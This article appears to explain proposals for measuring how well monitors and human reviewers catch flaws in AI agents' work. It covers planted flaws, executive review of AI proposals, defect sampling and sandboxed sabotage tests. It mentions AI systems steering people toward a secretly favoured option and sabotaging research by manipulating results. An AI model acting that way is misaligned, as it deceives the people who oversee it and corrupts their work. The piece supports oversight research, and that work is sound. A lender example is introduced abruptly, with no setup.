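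On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or at most about one in a million of the total. An estimated 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's coding agents' sessions went on to further review.

These estimates are for dedicated safety review, so they probably leave out much of the checking that engineers do in their normal work, such as reading an agent's code before using it. The 50 transcripts aren't a random sample either, since AI systems filter the flagged ones first. Still, only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so the filter largely determines what people can catch. If an incident produced 5,000 flagged transcripts, people reading 50 a week would need about two years to finish, although a company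 could presumably work faster in an emergency.

Pistillo and colleagues propose an end-to-end test of this process. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and report the share that neither the monitors nor the people identify. The result would depend on what counts as identifying a flaw. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, the monitors flag 900, the filter sends 20 of those to people, and people stop 15. The miss rate is 10% if a flag is enough, but 98.5% if somebody has to stop the flaw. A flag that nobody reads doesn't remove a security hole, so a flaw should count as caught only if a person or a program stops it.

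A single rate would also hide how well the people did. In this example, they caught 15 of the 20 flaws that reached them, or 75%. Pistillo and colleagues particularly want to know about human reviewers, so companies would have to report results for each step.

They also propose testing the people who authorise major decisions, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model inside the company. AI agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report the share that people override. There is good reason to run such a test, because people in the trial described earlier chose the AI's secretly favoured option 86% of the time.

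Testing executives' review of major proposals would be harder than testing routine review. A company makes few such decisions, so it might take years to collect enough results to estimate how often executives catch planted errors. Executives also discuss major proposals with colleagues, who may start work on a planted one before anyone reveals the test. The company could instead run an exercise using realistic past decisions, but the executives would then know that their answers would have no real effect. Either kind of test should also include sound proposals, to measure false alarms.

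The companies would first have to specify which decisions only people may make. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't announced which.

The company statements they cite are consistent with their claim that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries and human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Neither statement rules out a small or unpublished test.

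Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, tests AI companies' automated monitors, so it could benefit if governments required more testing of this kind. That is a reason to seek other opinions on whether seeded flaws are the best measure and who should plant them. It doesn't undermine the arithmetic, which readers can check against the companies' figures.

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a reporting standard that includes these measures, and independent or government assessors to examine what companies report. Publishing the results may not be enough for outsiders to judge them. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. A company that withholds its planted errors for security reasons could at least publish the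 number of each type, how hard they were to find, and the share caught at each step.

### Planted errors and defects found later

Chan and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use planted errors. A company would take random samples of its AI-generated code, data analyses and training logs, and track the defects found in them. For each output, it would record whether a person reviewed it, the kind of review, and how much AI helped. It could then compare defects under different levels of review.

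This measure counts natural errors, so nobody has to make realistic fakes or worry that one will escape. It can also reveal types of error that a controller wouldn't have thought to plant. But it misses every error that nobody finds, which can make review look much better than it is.

Suppose the lender's model makes 40 natural errors. Reviewers catch 20, the credit committee later finds 5, and nobody finds the other 15. The records show 20 of 25 known errors caught in review, so the catch rate appears to be 80% when it is really 50%. If the lender then hires auditors who find another 10, the apparent rate falls to 57%, although the reviewers' work has not changed. An organisation that judged its reviewers by this figure would have a reason not to look for more errors.

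| | Planted errors | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of errors | Known | Unknown |
| Main blind spot | Types of error that nobody thought to plant | Errors that nobody ever finds |
| When results arrive | At the end of the test | Sometimes years later |
| Main source of distortion | The planted errors may be easier or harder than natural ones | The result depends on how hard people look after release |

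Comparing levels of review can also mislead. If the lender gives its riskiest borrowers a second reading, those assessments may contain more defects than the others, even if the second reading helps. To learn whether it helps, the lender would have to assign second readings at random among similar borrowers.

Chan and colleagues also identify several practical problems. People agree more easily on what counts as a defect in code than in a scientific paper. Many outputs combine human and AI work, so a company has to record who wrote which part. Later checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones. Because the results could reveal weak oversight, companies may be reluctant to share them.

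The same researchers suggest a companion measure that is closer to a planted-error test. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment, for example by manipulating results, and record the share of attempts that the company's oversight catches. This would test protection against sabotage, but it wouldn't show how often the AI would attempt sabotage without being told to, or how well people catch unintentional mistakes.

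In ordinary analysis, defects found later can be used as models for planted errors, as can errors found in an audit. If the lender's committee finds three assessments that leave out an auditor's warning, planting similar omissions would show whether reviewers miss most omissions of this kind or had just missed three unusual cases.
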